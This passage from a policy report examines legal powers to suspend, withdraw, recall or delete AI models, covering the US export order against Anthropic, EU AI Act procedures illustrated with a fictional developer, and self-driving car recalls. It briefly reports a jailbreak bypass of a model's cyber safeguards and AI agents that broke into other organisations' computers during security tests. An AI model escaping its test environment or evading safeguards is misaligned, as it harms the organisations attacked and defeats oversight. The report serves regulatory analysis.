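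| Discoverability | Finding it requires specialist knowledge | The method is already widely known online |

If Anthropic's comparison tests are right, Amazon's bypass would score low on capability gain. The two sides would probably still have disagreed about breadth, since Anthropic called the bypass narrow and Sacks described it as a way to reach Mythos's cyber abilities. With a shared scale, they could at least have tested this, for example by trying the same technique on twenty different hacking tasks.

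Anthropic promised to begin deploying protections immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are already using to devastating effect on power grids or banks, but the draft gives no score at which Anthropic would suspend a model or a government should order it to. The first criterion, capability gain, also favors Anthropic's side of the argument. If several companies' models could help design the same dangerous attack, a jailbreak of any one of them would score low on this criterion, even though the attack might be devastating.

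### From an export licence to a worldwide shutdown

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian products, software and technology that could also have military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations. BIS usually restricts an item by publishing a rule, but it can act faster by sending an "is informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for particular exports. BIS has regularly used these letters to restrict sales of semiconductors and chipmaking equipment to specific buyers linked to China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Before June 2026, it had never used one to restrict all non-Americans worldwide.

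Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explained. The first is a regulation that allows the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. That purpose fits poorly with a restriction that also covered a Canadian lawyer using Fable to draft contracts. Under the regulation, published on the BIS website, officials also start from a presumption of refusing such licences. Anthropic would therefore have had little hope of getting a licence for its ordinary foreign customers, and it regained access by negotiating with Lutnick instead.

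The second provision is the 2018 Act's section on emerging technologies essential to national security. In the text published by GovInfo, it allows interim controls, including "by informing a person that a license is required for export". But those controls apply to technologies the government has identified through a process that includes public notice and comment. If the department had to complete that process before sending the letter, this provision does not authorize the letter. If "interim" allows the department to act first and consult later, the letter is easier to defend.

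### Is using a hosted model an export?

Even a valid licence requirement applies only to exports and similar transfers, but the regulations count some events inside the United States as exports. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreign person in the country, the release is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residence. Suppose the fictional developer Alder employs a French engineer in California on a temporary visa. If the weights of its model Heron are controlled technology and Alder lets her copy them, the law treats this as an export to France.

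Letting the same engineer ask Heron a question is different. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.15 Release*, technology is released when a foreign person inspects an item in a way that reveals the technology or source code, or receives either in a spoken or written exchange. A customer of a hosted model types a prompt and gets an answer without seeing the weights, architecture or code.

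Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, identified three things the government might have been controlling. The first is the model weights, which fit the regulations best, but a rule about them would affect only people who can get at the files, such as Anthropic's foreign employees. The second is particular answers, which might count because the regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, such as equipment for cyberattacks. That could justify blocking dangerous answers, but it could justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not separate those answers from the rest, which was in dispute. The third is access itself, which the letter restricted and which has the weakest legal basis.

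BIS had previously taken a narrower view. According to Mayer Brown, BIS advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules when no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the rules to remote access. The House would have had little reason to pass it if BIS already had that power.

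The government's best answer is probably distillation, the method Alder's competitor used to build Wren from Heron's answers. If a foreign laboratory can do the same, giving it access may amount to handing over part of the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* replies by comparing AI models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write, but excludes object code, which computers run. An engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code with a lot of work, yet BIS does not treat sharing object code with a foreigner in the United States as an export. It is hard to see why the possibility of laborious copying should matter for AI models but not for other software.

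Under the rules as written, ordinary use of a hosted model is probably not a release. Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government and thought its legal framework plausible on its face, although he too doubted that remote use was an export. The regulations also exempt software widely distributed to the public, which the Harvard Law Review essay describes as a plausible defence for Fable. A developer that had posted its weights publicly would have a stronger claim to that exemption, so export controls may work least well against models with public weights, which are the hardest to withdraw.

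### The Legion lawsuit and the missing procedure

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported Legion's argument that the order interfered with its contractual right to use the model and exceeded the government's powers under the 2018 Act. Legion asked the judge to cancel the order and indicated that it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Sawicki's *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (2026) reported on 7 July that Legion had dropped its claims after Lutnick lifted the controls.

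The government could issue another order like this one and again face no court ruling. Anthropic's models were offline for 18 days, long enough to harm customers but short for a lawsuit. The 2018 Act also exempts export decisions from the statute judges usually apply to decide whether an agency acted reasonably, so a challenger mostly has to argue that the department exceeded its legal powers or violated the Constitution. A company that needs the department's goodwill for its next release may also prefer not to sue.

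Four members of the House, two from each party, raised the other objections in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked when the government had first raised its concerns with Anthropic, and whether the company had received the evidence and a chance to fix the problem. They also asked who had evaluated the model, whether rival models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the controls lifted. Anthropic has said that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Bills for a standing shutdown power would try to provide that process.

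Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, defended the decision before a House committee in July. According to S&P Global (2026), Kessler said that it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, and that an "is informed" letter, unlike a licence decision, does not need other departments' approval. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, Kessler pointed to CAISI as the part of the department that assesses models. By Anthropic's account, CAISI later judged even the original safeguards extraordinarily strong. Strong safeguards can still have a gap, so the two positions are compatible, but Lutnick's letter contained no evaluation that Anthropic could use to check them.

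The lack of a stated standard also made it hard to rule out retaliation. The Pentagon had earlier labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the export order, though Sacks denied that the two disputes were connected. In August a federal judge found the Pentagon's measures unlawful, according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). That ruling did not concern the Commerce Department's order and is not evidence of Lutnick's motives. A published test applied to every developer would have let Anthropic show whether the government had treated it differently.

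The letter made a voluntary system look less voluntary to other companies. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to share powerful models with the government for up to 30 days before release. Kessler told the committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not take part. On the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI, which had not been sent such a letter, said it had limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request.

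### Why the shutdown took only hours

Anthropic could cut off Fable's users less than five hours after receiving the letter because both models were hosted and no customer held the weights. Nobody had to find the customers, identify copies or rely on users to delete anything. Restoring access was just as simple in principle, since the models were intact. In practice, Anthropic brought Fable back on its own services first and on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds later. Anthropic described the order as "recalling" a commercial model, but it was effectively a suspension.

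The same letter could not have switched off downloaded copies of an open-weight model. It also could not take back the answers users had saved during Fable's first three days, including any that a competitor had collected for distillation.

The control also cut off Americans, whom the government never meant to affect, because Anthropic had not verified its customers' nationality. A company that had done so could have blocked only the foreign ones, as the letter required. Reddie (2026) argues in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that controlling access in this way shifts responsibility to developers, which must monitor users and judge their intentions.

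Foreign politicians noticed how quickly the models went offline. Nolan reported that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in the UK had been using Fable, and that the former French prime minister Édouard Philippe warned that others can unplug infrastructure they control. A foreign hospital could protect itself by running a model on its own machines. If many do, a future order like Lutnick's will reach fewer of the copies in use.

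## Withdrawal and recall under the EU AI Act

Unlike the American laws used against OpenAI, the European Union's AI Act names withdrawal and recall as remedies. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose AI model, and to fine it for refusing. The Commission uses these powers through its AI Office. No request to withdraw a model had become public by early December 2026.

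A general-purpose model can competently perform a wide range of tasks, as large language models do. Its developer, which the Act calls the provider, must document the model and have a policy for respecting copyright. Providers of models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from attackers. The Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can designate other models. The rules apply to providers anywhere in the world that place a model on the EU market. Providers of models placed on that market before August 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's blog.

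### From a false report to a withdrawal request

Suppose the fictional developer Alder released a model called Heron in the EU in early 2026, and Heron is capable enough to count as a systemic risk. Alder told the AI Office in a safety report that Heron had given testers no useful help with nerve agents, but the testers had obtained usable instructions. An employee now sends the test logs to the AI Office.

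The AI Office would probably start by talking to Alder. The European Commission, in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, calls "technical compliance dialogues" with providers its first tool of choice, and says it may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not enough.

If the talks fail, the Commission can send a formal request for information under Article 91 that sets a deadline and warns of fines for misleading answers. The Commission asks Alder for the safety report and the raw test results. Alder's lawyers may reply on its behalf, but Alder remains fully responsible for what they send. The lawyers send the same false report and an edited set of logs.

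The AI Office can then evaluate Heron itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of member-state representatives. It may do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the Office to demand the weights, the source code, access to the servers that run the model, and any access that Alder's own employees have. The Commission can also make Alder turn off logging, so that the company cannot see which questions the evaluators ask. Otherwise Alder could train Heron to refuse only those questions and leave the rest of the problem unfixed.

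After the evaluators get the nerve-agent instructions, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", in which Alder can offer commitments, such as a filter for chemical-weapons questions and outside testing every three months. Under Article 93, the Commission can make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, compares this to EU competition law, where companies offer to change their behaviour and the Commission closes the case without finding an infringement. Alder could still lie in the dialogue, for example about how often the filter works. The Commission can reopen the proceedings if it closed them on the basis of incomplete, incorrect or misleading information, or if Alder breaks its commitments.

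If the Commission is not satisfied with Alder's offer, it can request measures under Article 93. These can be steps to meet the basic duties, steps to reduce a risk, or a restriction, withdrawal or recall of the model. To require Alder to reduce a risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk. The clause on withdrawal requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate", although a court would probably expect strong evidence before accepting that a company had to take its main product off the market.

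Withdrawal depends on the danger a model poses, not on whether its developer lied. If the evaluation had shown that Heron was harmless despite Alder's false report, the Commission could easily justify a fine but not a withdrawal. It could also ask an honest developer to withdraw a dangerous model.

The procedural rules let the Commission skip some of these steps in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and, at first sight, an infringement of the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings for a fine. With convincing test logs, it could stop Heron's supply without waiting for an evaluation. Alder could challenge the legal basis for this by arguing that the Commission had given itself a power that the EU's legislators never granted. The Act required the Commission to write detailed rules for evaluations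 and fines, but its articles on general-purpose models do not mention interim bans.

### The fine

Before fining Alder, the Commission must send it preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. Article 101 caps the fine at 3% of the company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Alder's turnover was €2 billion, the maximum would be €60 million. For a company with a turnover of €300 million, 3% is only €9 million, so the maximum would be €15 million. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase it.

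Supplying misleading information, ignoring an information request and obstructing an evaluation are each offences in their own right, as the lawyer Elisabetta Righini noted in The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. The Commission could therefore fine Alder for the edited logs even if Heron turned out to be safe. It would have to show that Alder acted intentionally or negligently, so even a careless mistake could be punished. Article 101 sets a single limit of 3% of turnover for fines on providers of general-purpose models. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1% for failures to provide information, but that limit applies to companies that mislead regulators about AI systems.

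It is less clear whether the Commission could fine Alder for misleading information in the original report, which Alder sent before receiving a formal request. The Commission can avoid this problem by formally requesting the report, as it did here. If Alder then sends the same misleading report, it clearly commits the offence. The offence concerns information given to the Commission, so it would not cover a false claim in a system card that Alder publishes for its customers.

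Alder could also refuse to withdraw Heron. Article 93 allows the Commission to "request" a withdrawal, and the penalty for ignoring the request is a fine. If Heron earns €400 million a year in the EU, Alder might prefer to pay a €60 million fine and keep Heron on the market. Article 101 mentions periodic penalty payments, which increase for as long as a company refuses, but it does not specify when the Commission may impose them on a model provider or how large they can be. The Commission could try to fine Alder again for continuing to refuse, but Alder would probably challenge its power to do so in court.

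### What recall means for downloaded weights

Article 3 of the Act defines withdrawal and recall. Withdrawal is any measure meant to keep an AI system that is still in the supply chain from being supplied on the EU market. Recall is any measure meant to return a system already supplied to deployers to its provider, take it out of service or disable it. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes.

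The Act defines withdrawal and recall for AI systems, which are finished products such as chatbots, and not for the models inside them. Article 93 applies the same words to models without redefining them. The Commission would presumably use the same definitions for models, which is straightforward when the developer hosts the model. Alder would stop selling access to Heron in the EU and cut off its existing customers there. It could keep selling Heron in the United States, because the Act governs only the EU market.

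Marsh Health, the hospital software company that licensed Heron's weights, is harder to deal with. The Commission's request binds Alder, so Alder has to get the weights back or persuade Marsh Health to delete them. If the licence has no clause allowing Alder to demand their return or deletion, Marsh Health could refuse.

A recall might not remove the copies that the laboratory Brightwater posted online, because the Act defines a recall by its aim, not its success. Alder could ask Hugging Face to remove the files, write to every user it can identify, publish a warning and end its own support for Heron. It might then have complied in full while thousands of copies were still running. A hobbyist who runs Heron at home is not a deployer, so even a fully successful recall would not have to reach that copy.

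The Commission could not simply send the same request to the volunteers who made Heron-Law and Heron-Code, because Article 93 applies to providers. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model generally becomes the provider of the new version only if the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning takes far less. To make websites or internet companies block the files, authorities would have to rely on other laws.

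A more useful request would therefore list specific actions, so that the Commission can check whether Alder has taken them. For example, the Commission could ask Alder to end all EU access, instruct every licensee to delete the weights, and send it the licensees' written confirmations, all within ten days. A request that only says "recall Heron" would leave Alder to decide how hard to try.

### Open-source models

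Developers who release a model under a free and open licence, with its weights and architecture public, are exempt from some of the documentation that the Act requires for regulators and business customers. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, as the news site Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. Article 93 contains no exception for open models, so the Commission can ask for their withdrawal too.

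Making that request effective is much harder, partly because published weights cannot be called back. *Free, Open, and Untouchable?* (Cerqueira Da Costa, 2026) points out that a developer with no EU office or revenue also has little reason to obey. It gives the example of Clearview AI, an American facial-recognition company that has refused to pay roughly €100 million in European data-protection fines. It also notes that when Meta, which does have EU offices, declined to release certain Llama models in the EU, Europeans could still get them easily from a download site.

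EU legislators have acknowledged, in a narrower setting, that openly released models are harder to control. A 2026 amendment bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without consent, if their providers have not taken reasonable precautions. Its preamble says that when users get around those precautions, the provider's response should be reasonable given how it released the system, and mentions open-source releases. If the Commission took the same approach to recall, it would expect less from a developer that had published its weights than from one that hosts its model. The precautions taken before release would then matter more for developers that publish their weights.

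### High-risk systems and national authorities

National authorities oversee most finished AI products. The strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or in medical devices that need an independent safety check. Suppose Marsh Health builds a dosage tool for hospitals on Heron, relying on Alder's false guarantee that it had tested Heron on drug dosages, and the tool makes dangerous errors.

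Under Article 20 of the Act's original text, once Marsh Health has reason to think that a high-risk system breaks the rules, it must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system without waiting for an order. It must also tell its distributors and the hospitals that use the system. These duties apply even though Marsh Health believed Alder.

If Marsh Health does nothing, a national authority can act under Article 79. An authority with good reason to think that an AI system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must check whether the system complies with the Act. If the system does not comply, the authority requires the company to fix, withdraw or recall it within 15 working days at most. If the company fails to act, the authority must restrict, withdraw or recall the system on its national market and notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them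 objects within three months, the Act treats the measure as justified, and authorities in the other member states must also take suitable measures. A false assurance given to one hospital supplier could therefore lead to a system's removal across the EU, and no one would have to prove who lied.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved some of these cases to Brussels. It also postponed the main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Until then, a national authority has few AI Act requirements against which to judge Marsh Health's tool, although medical-device law provides its own recall powers. The Omnibus did not change Articles 20 and 79 or the Commission's powers over general-purpose models.

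It did give the AI Office sole responsibility for most AI systems that a company builds on its own model, and for those that form part of the largest online platforms and search engines. If Alder sold Heron as a chatbot app, the app would fall into this group. Exceptions include medical devices and other regulated products, which stay with national authorities even if the same company made both the model and the product.

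| | Heron itself | Alder's chatbot app | Marsh Health's dosage tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | The Commission | The AI Office | National authorities |
| What they can do | Request restriction, withdrawal or recall | Order withdrawal or recall | Order it, then act themselves on the national market |
| Time to comply | Set by the Commission | A "reasonable period" | 15 working days at most |
| Can a company's commitments become binding? | Yes | Yes | Article 79 has no such procedure |
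| Daily penalties for refusing | Unclear | Up to 5% of average daily turnover | Depends on national law |

The daily penalties make the chatbot easier to withdraw than the model. Alder's average daily turnover is about €5.5 million, so refusing an order could cost it up to roughly €274,000 a day, or €100 million over a year, on top of a fine. The AI Office can also recover the cost of its investigation. But it must identify a rule that the chatbot has broken, and a general-purpose chatbot that is not high-risk has few duties under the Act beyond transparency and avoiding prohibited uses. Nerve-agent instructions fall mainly under the rules on models, where the sanctions are weaker.

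### What the AI Office has done since August

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. One set covered security, outside evaluations and how companies monitor the use of their models. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data and had not taken part in the informal dialogues. The Commission did not name the recipients, though Arab48 reported that some were Chinese.

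The most serious cases concern OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models broke into other organisations' computers during security tests in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reported that the AI Office sent both companies formal requests for information because it considered the documents they had volunteered insufficient. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reported that they replied on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

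Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, and OpenAI's agents ran on experimental models. But providers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce risks that arise during development, and Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. Even if the Commission wins that argument, withdrawal would achieve little for a model that was never on sale. A fine or binding commitments about test environments would suit the case better.

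The Commission also has to consider how Washington would respond. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and he threatened large tariffs after it fined Google in July. A request to withdraw a leading American model would probably provoke a stronger reaction than a fine.

### Can the AI Office check what developers tell it?

Cerqueira Da Costa argued before the powers took effect that regulators could read companies' statements but could not verify them. That is less true now. The AI Office has appointed a lead scientific adviser, and the Commission is building secure test environments so that it does not have to rely only on what providers say, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Before August, the EU spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos model, and the company agreed in June. The Commission can now set a deadline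 for access and fine a company that misses it.

Staffing is a bigger problem. Christoph wrote in May that the unit responsible for the riskiest models was small and that few outside experts were qualified to test them. He also wrote that the think tank Pour Demain had recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Omnibus requires the AI Office to have "adequate resources" but leaves the amount to the ordinary EU budget process. It also adds to the Office's work by making it responsible for most of the chatbots and other systems that companies build on their own models.

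Even with more staff, testing may not show whether Alder's report was true. If evaluators get nerve-agent instructions out of Heron, they have shown that the report was false, but if they fail, the report may be true or they may not have found the right way to ask. Alder's internal records would settle the matter faster, and the Commission can demand them, but it has to know what to ask for. The whistleblower tool that the AI Office has launched may therefore do as much to expose a false report as its power to test the model.

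## Suspended permits and recalls of self-driving software

Regulators of self-driving cars have powers that regulators of general-purpose AI models mostly lack. In California, a company needs a state permit to run driverless cars on public roads, which the state can suspend. Nationwide, a manufacturer that finds a safety defect in its vehicles or their software must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and fix it for free. US law calls this a recall even if no vehicle is returned. The robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo and the carmaker Tesla have all recalled software since 2023.

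### Cruise loses its permits

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the evening of 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

The next day Cruise met officials from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). According to the DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023), Cruise did not mention the dragging and showed them a video that ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and received the full footage on 13 October. A Cruise spokesperson, quoted by Vice, disputed that the company had failed to provide the full video at the meeting.

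On 24 October the DMV suspended two of Cruise's permits, one for commercial service and one for testing without a driver. It suspended the commercial permit on the grounds that the cars were unsafe and that Cruise had "misrepresented any information related to safety" of its technology. The misrepresentation rule, as quoted in the order, has no good-faith exception like the one in California's SB 53, and the DMV counted an omission as a misrepresentation. The crash involved a car on the commercial permit, but the DMV suspended the testing permit too because it was concerned that the test cars would behave the same way (California DMV, 2023).

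The suspensions took effect immediately and had no end date. Cruise had to stop running driverless cars until it showed the DMV that it had corrected the problems, and police could impound any it ran before then. Cruise could request a hearing, but this would not pause the suspensions. The California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) added that Cruise could continue testing with a safety driver. The DMV's order explained why it was necessary, unlike the Commerce Secretary's letter to Anthropic in June 2026.

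The order applied only in California. Two days later Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet voluntarily.

### The recall and the penalties

Cruise filed a recall with NHTSA on 7 November. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023), the software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and the car was designed to pull out of traffic after a side impact. Cruise wrote an update that would have kept the car still. It identified 950 affected units from its software release records, and had nobody to notify because Cruise or GM owned every car. Cruise installed the update on its supervised test cars and promised to install it on the driverless ones before they went back into service.

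Officials later penalized Cruise for what it had told them. In June 2024 Cruise agreed to pay $112,500 to settle with the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues the permits for carrying passengers in driverless cars. Claims Journal (2024) reported that this was the maximum penalty of $7,500 a day for the 15 days Cruise had withheld information.

At the time, NHTSA required companies to report certain crashes within one day and again on the tenth day, with a written account of events before, during and after the crash. Cruise left the dragging out of both reports, although it had sent NHTSA the full video the day it filed the first. Under NHTSA's *Consent Order*, signed in September 2024, Cruise paid $1.5 million and agreed to report on its operations, software updates and safety measures every 90 days for two years.

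In November 2024, Cruise resolved a criminal charge over the first report. It admitted giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). It paid another $500,000 under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which lets prosecutors revive the charge if Cruise breaks the terms.

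The three penalties total about $2.1 million, a small sum for a business that had lost billions. The suspension probably hurt Cruise much more. Its driverless permits were still suspended in September 2024, when it announced it would return to two California cities with human drivers and no public passengers, NBC Bay Area reported. That December, GM stopped funding Cruise and left the robotaxi business, according to KQED's *After Losing Billions, GM Ends Effort to Develop Cruise Robotaxis*. GM might have left such an expensive business even without the suspension.

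### Tesla's remote recall

Tesla's recall concerned Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed while a human driver remains responsible. NHTSA had spent two years investigating roughly 1,000 crashes in which drivers were using Autopilot, and concluded that it gave them a false sense of security. The agency began discussing its concerns with Tesla in October 2023, and Tesla filed a recall on 12 December. Tesla accepted that Autopilot's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse".

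The recall covered every Tesla model equipped with Autopilot, and Tesla sent the fix over the internet. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) lists 2,031,220 recalled vehicles. Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of them (98.8%) by its January 2026 report, leaving about 23,700 without the fix.

An installed update may not solve the problem. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a "recall query" to investigate whether the remedy in Tesla's Autopilot recall was adequate. Part of the update took effect only if the owner opted in, and drivers could easily reverse it, according to ABC 17 News' *Safety regulator probing whether Tesla’s recall of 2 million vehicles with Autopilot*.

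NHTSA also tested the update with the driver-monitoring camera obscured and found no difference in how the car began warning the driver. PropertyCasualty360's *NHTSA questions if Tesla recall fixed Autopilot faults* (2024) reports that at least 20 crashes involved updated cars. The test is stronger evidence than the crashes, because 20 crashes among about two million cars could still be an improvement. To tell whether the crash rate fell, investigators would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update.

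NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by early December 2026, more than two and a half years after opening the query. Tesla has therefore almost completed the recall without any public finding that the remedy works.

### Waymo's repeated recalls

Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, owns its robotaxis and can update all of them itself. In December 2025 it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles because they sometimes drove past stopped school buses. It had already installed the new software on all of them when it filed NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), so the recall was in effect a public notice.

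NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles in November 2026 because most of the school-bus incidents had happened after the update. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Both claims can be true if Waymo improved the software again after the original fix failed.

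Waymo had similar trouble with roadworks. Its cars drove into closed freeway construction zones in April and May 2026, and in June it recalled the 3,871 units listed in NHTSA's acknowledgement. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* reports that Waymo paused freeway driving in May and resumed it in July. Three of its cars then entered another construction closure near San Francisco, and a fourth tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic.

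On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all Californian freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The ban will remain until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips in its other US markets too, but continued to carry passengers on ordinary streets, which the DMV's ban did not cover.

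Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, over how its cars handle closed freeway lanes and police officers directing traffic by hand. The recalls covered 4,488 vehicles, Waymo's entire driverless fleet, according to Rivers (2026), *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Waymo had finished the update for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

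Companies can recall software before they know how to fix it. In another 2026 recall, Waymo tightened its limits on driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it developed a permanent remedy. In such cases NHTSA requires an amended report describing the final fix. A recall does not force a company to stop using the product. Waymo's cars stayed off Californian freeways in November because the DMV had banned them.

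### What a working recall needs

These cases relied on a permit that an authority could suspend, a list of affected units, a way to update them remotely, a duty to report failures, and checks on whether the fix worked. A general-purpose AI model has some of these if its developer hosts it, but very few once people have downloaded it.

| | Driverless cars in California | Hosted AI model | Downloaded AI model |
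|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to suspend | Yes | No general permit | No general permit |
| List of units | Complete | Complete for the developer's servers | None, except for known licensees |
| Remote update | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duty to report | Specified crashes, by a set deadline | A narrow set of serious incidents | The same, if the developer finds out |
| Follow-up checks | Recall queries, crash reports, police | Tests and the developer's logs | Tests of the published version |

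A permit puts the burden of proof on the company. The DMV did not have to persuade a judge that Cruise was dangerous, and Cruise could not resume until it had satisfied the DMV. If the fictional developer Alder lied about its model Heron in its SB 53 framework, California would have to sue for a penalty, and Heron would stay online during the case. The export licence requirement that the US government imposed on Anthropic came closest to a permit suspension, but it relied on a law written for another purpose. Some proposals would require a licence for the most powerful models.

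California can also see whether a suspended company is still driving on its roads. But a regulator would need access to Alder's servers, or help from the cloud company that operates them, to find out whether Alder was secretly still running Heron for a few customers.

Cruise and Waymo could list every car because they owned them all, and Tesla could track the cars it had sold. Alder can also list the servers running Heron, but it could not count the copies made from the weights that the laboratory Brightwater posted online. A download counter does not help much, because one person may download a file twenty times, or download it once and copy it to a hundred computers.

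Remote updates work better for a hosted model than for a car. Alder can replace Heron on its own servers without waiting for two million vehicles to install an update, and customers cannot switch off the new safeguards unless Alder lets them. But Alder could replace a faulty version before investigators had examined it. NHTSA's agreement with Cruise partly addressed this problem by requiring a summary of every important software change. An AI regulator would also want Alder to keep the old version so that the regulator could repeat the original test.

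Alder has no such way to update weights that people have already downloaded, and those who wanted the dangerous ability would have a reason not to install a corrected version.

The duty to report is easier to apply to cars than to AI models because a crash is usually obvious. NHTSA asked Cruise specifically what happened after the crash, so prosecutors could compare its answer with the video. SB 53 defines reportable incidents so narrowly that it did not cover the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. A developer may also never learn that someone used its model to plan a crime, particularly if that person ran a downloaded copy.

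Follow-up checks matter because the first fix often fails. Waymo's school-bus problem continued after the update, and outsiders could see it happening. The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations. But when a hosted model gives someone dangerous instructions, the evidence is normally in a conversation that only the user and the developer can read, so regulators have to rely more on the developer's logs and on their own tests.

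Those tests should cover more than the reported failure. Anthropic's 99% figure for its new classifier covered only the technique in Amazon's report. Waymo's roadworks recall had the same weakness, since cars that passed every earlier construction zone in simulation could still misread the next one. A regulator checking a repaired Heron would need to test it with requests for nerve-agent instructions worded in ways Alder had not seen in advance, and repeat the tests after later updates.

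## Orders to delete models

A deletion order requires a company to destroy a model, whereas a company that recalls a product can usually keep and repair it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) first used this remedy in 2019 against the political consulting firm Cambridge Analytica, and later made it a regular part of its settlements. Most of the companies had misused personal data. Some had also made false promises, though these concerned people's photos or Facebook profiles rather than the safety of a model. The orders are still the closest American precedents for making a developer destroy a model over a false assurance.

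### Cambridge Analytica

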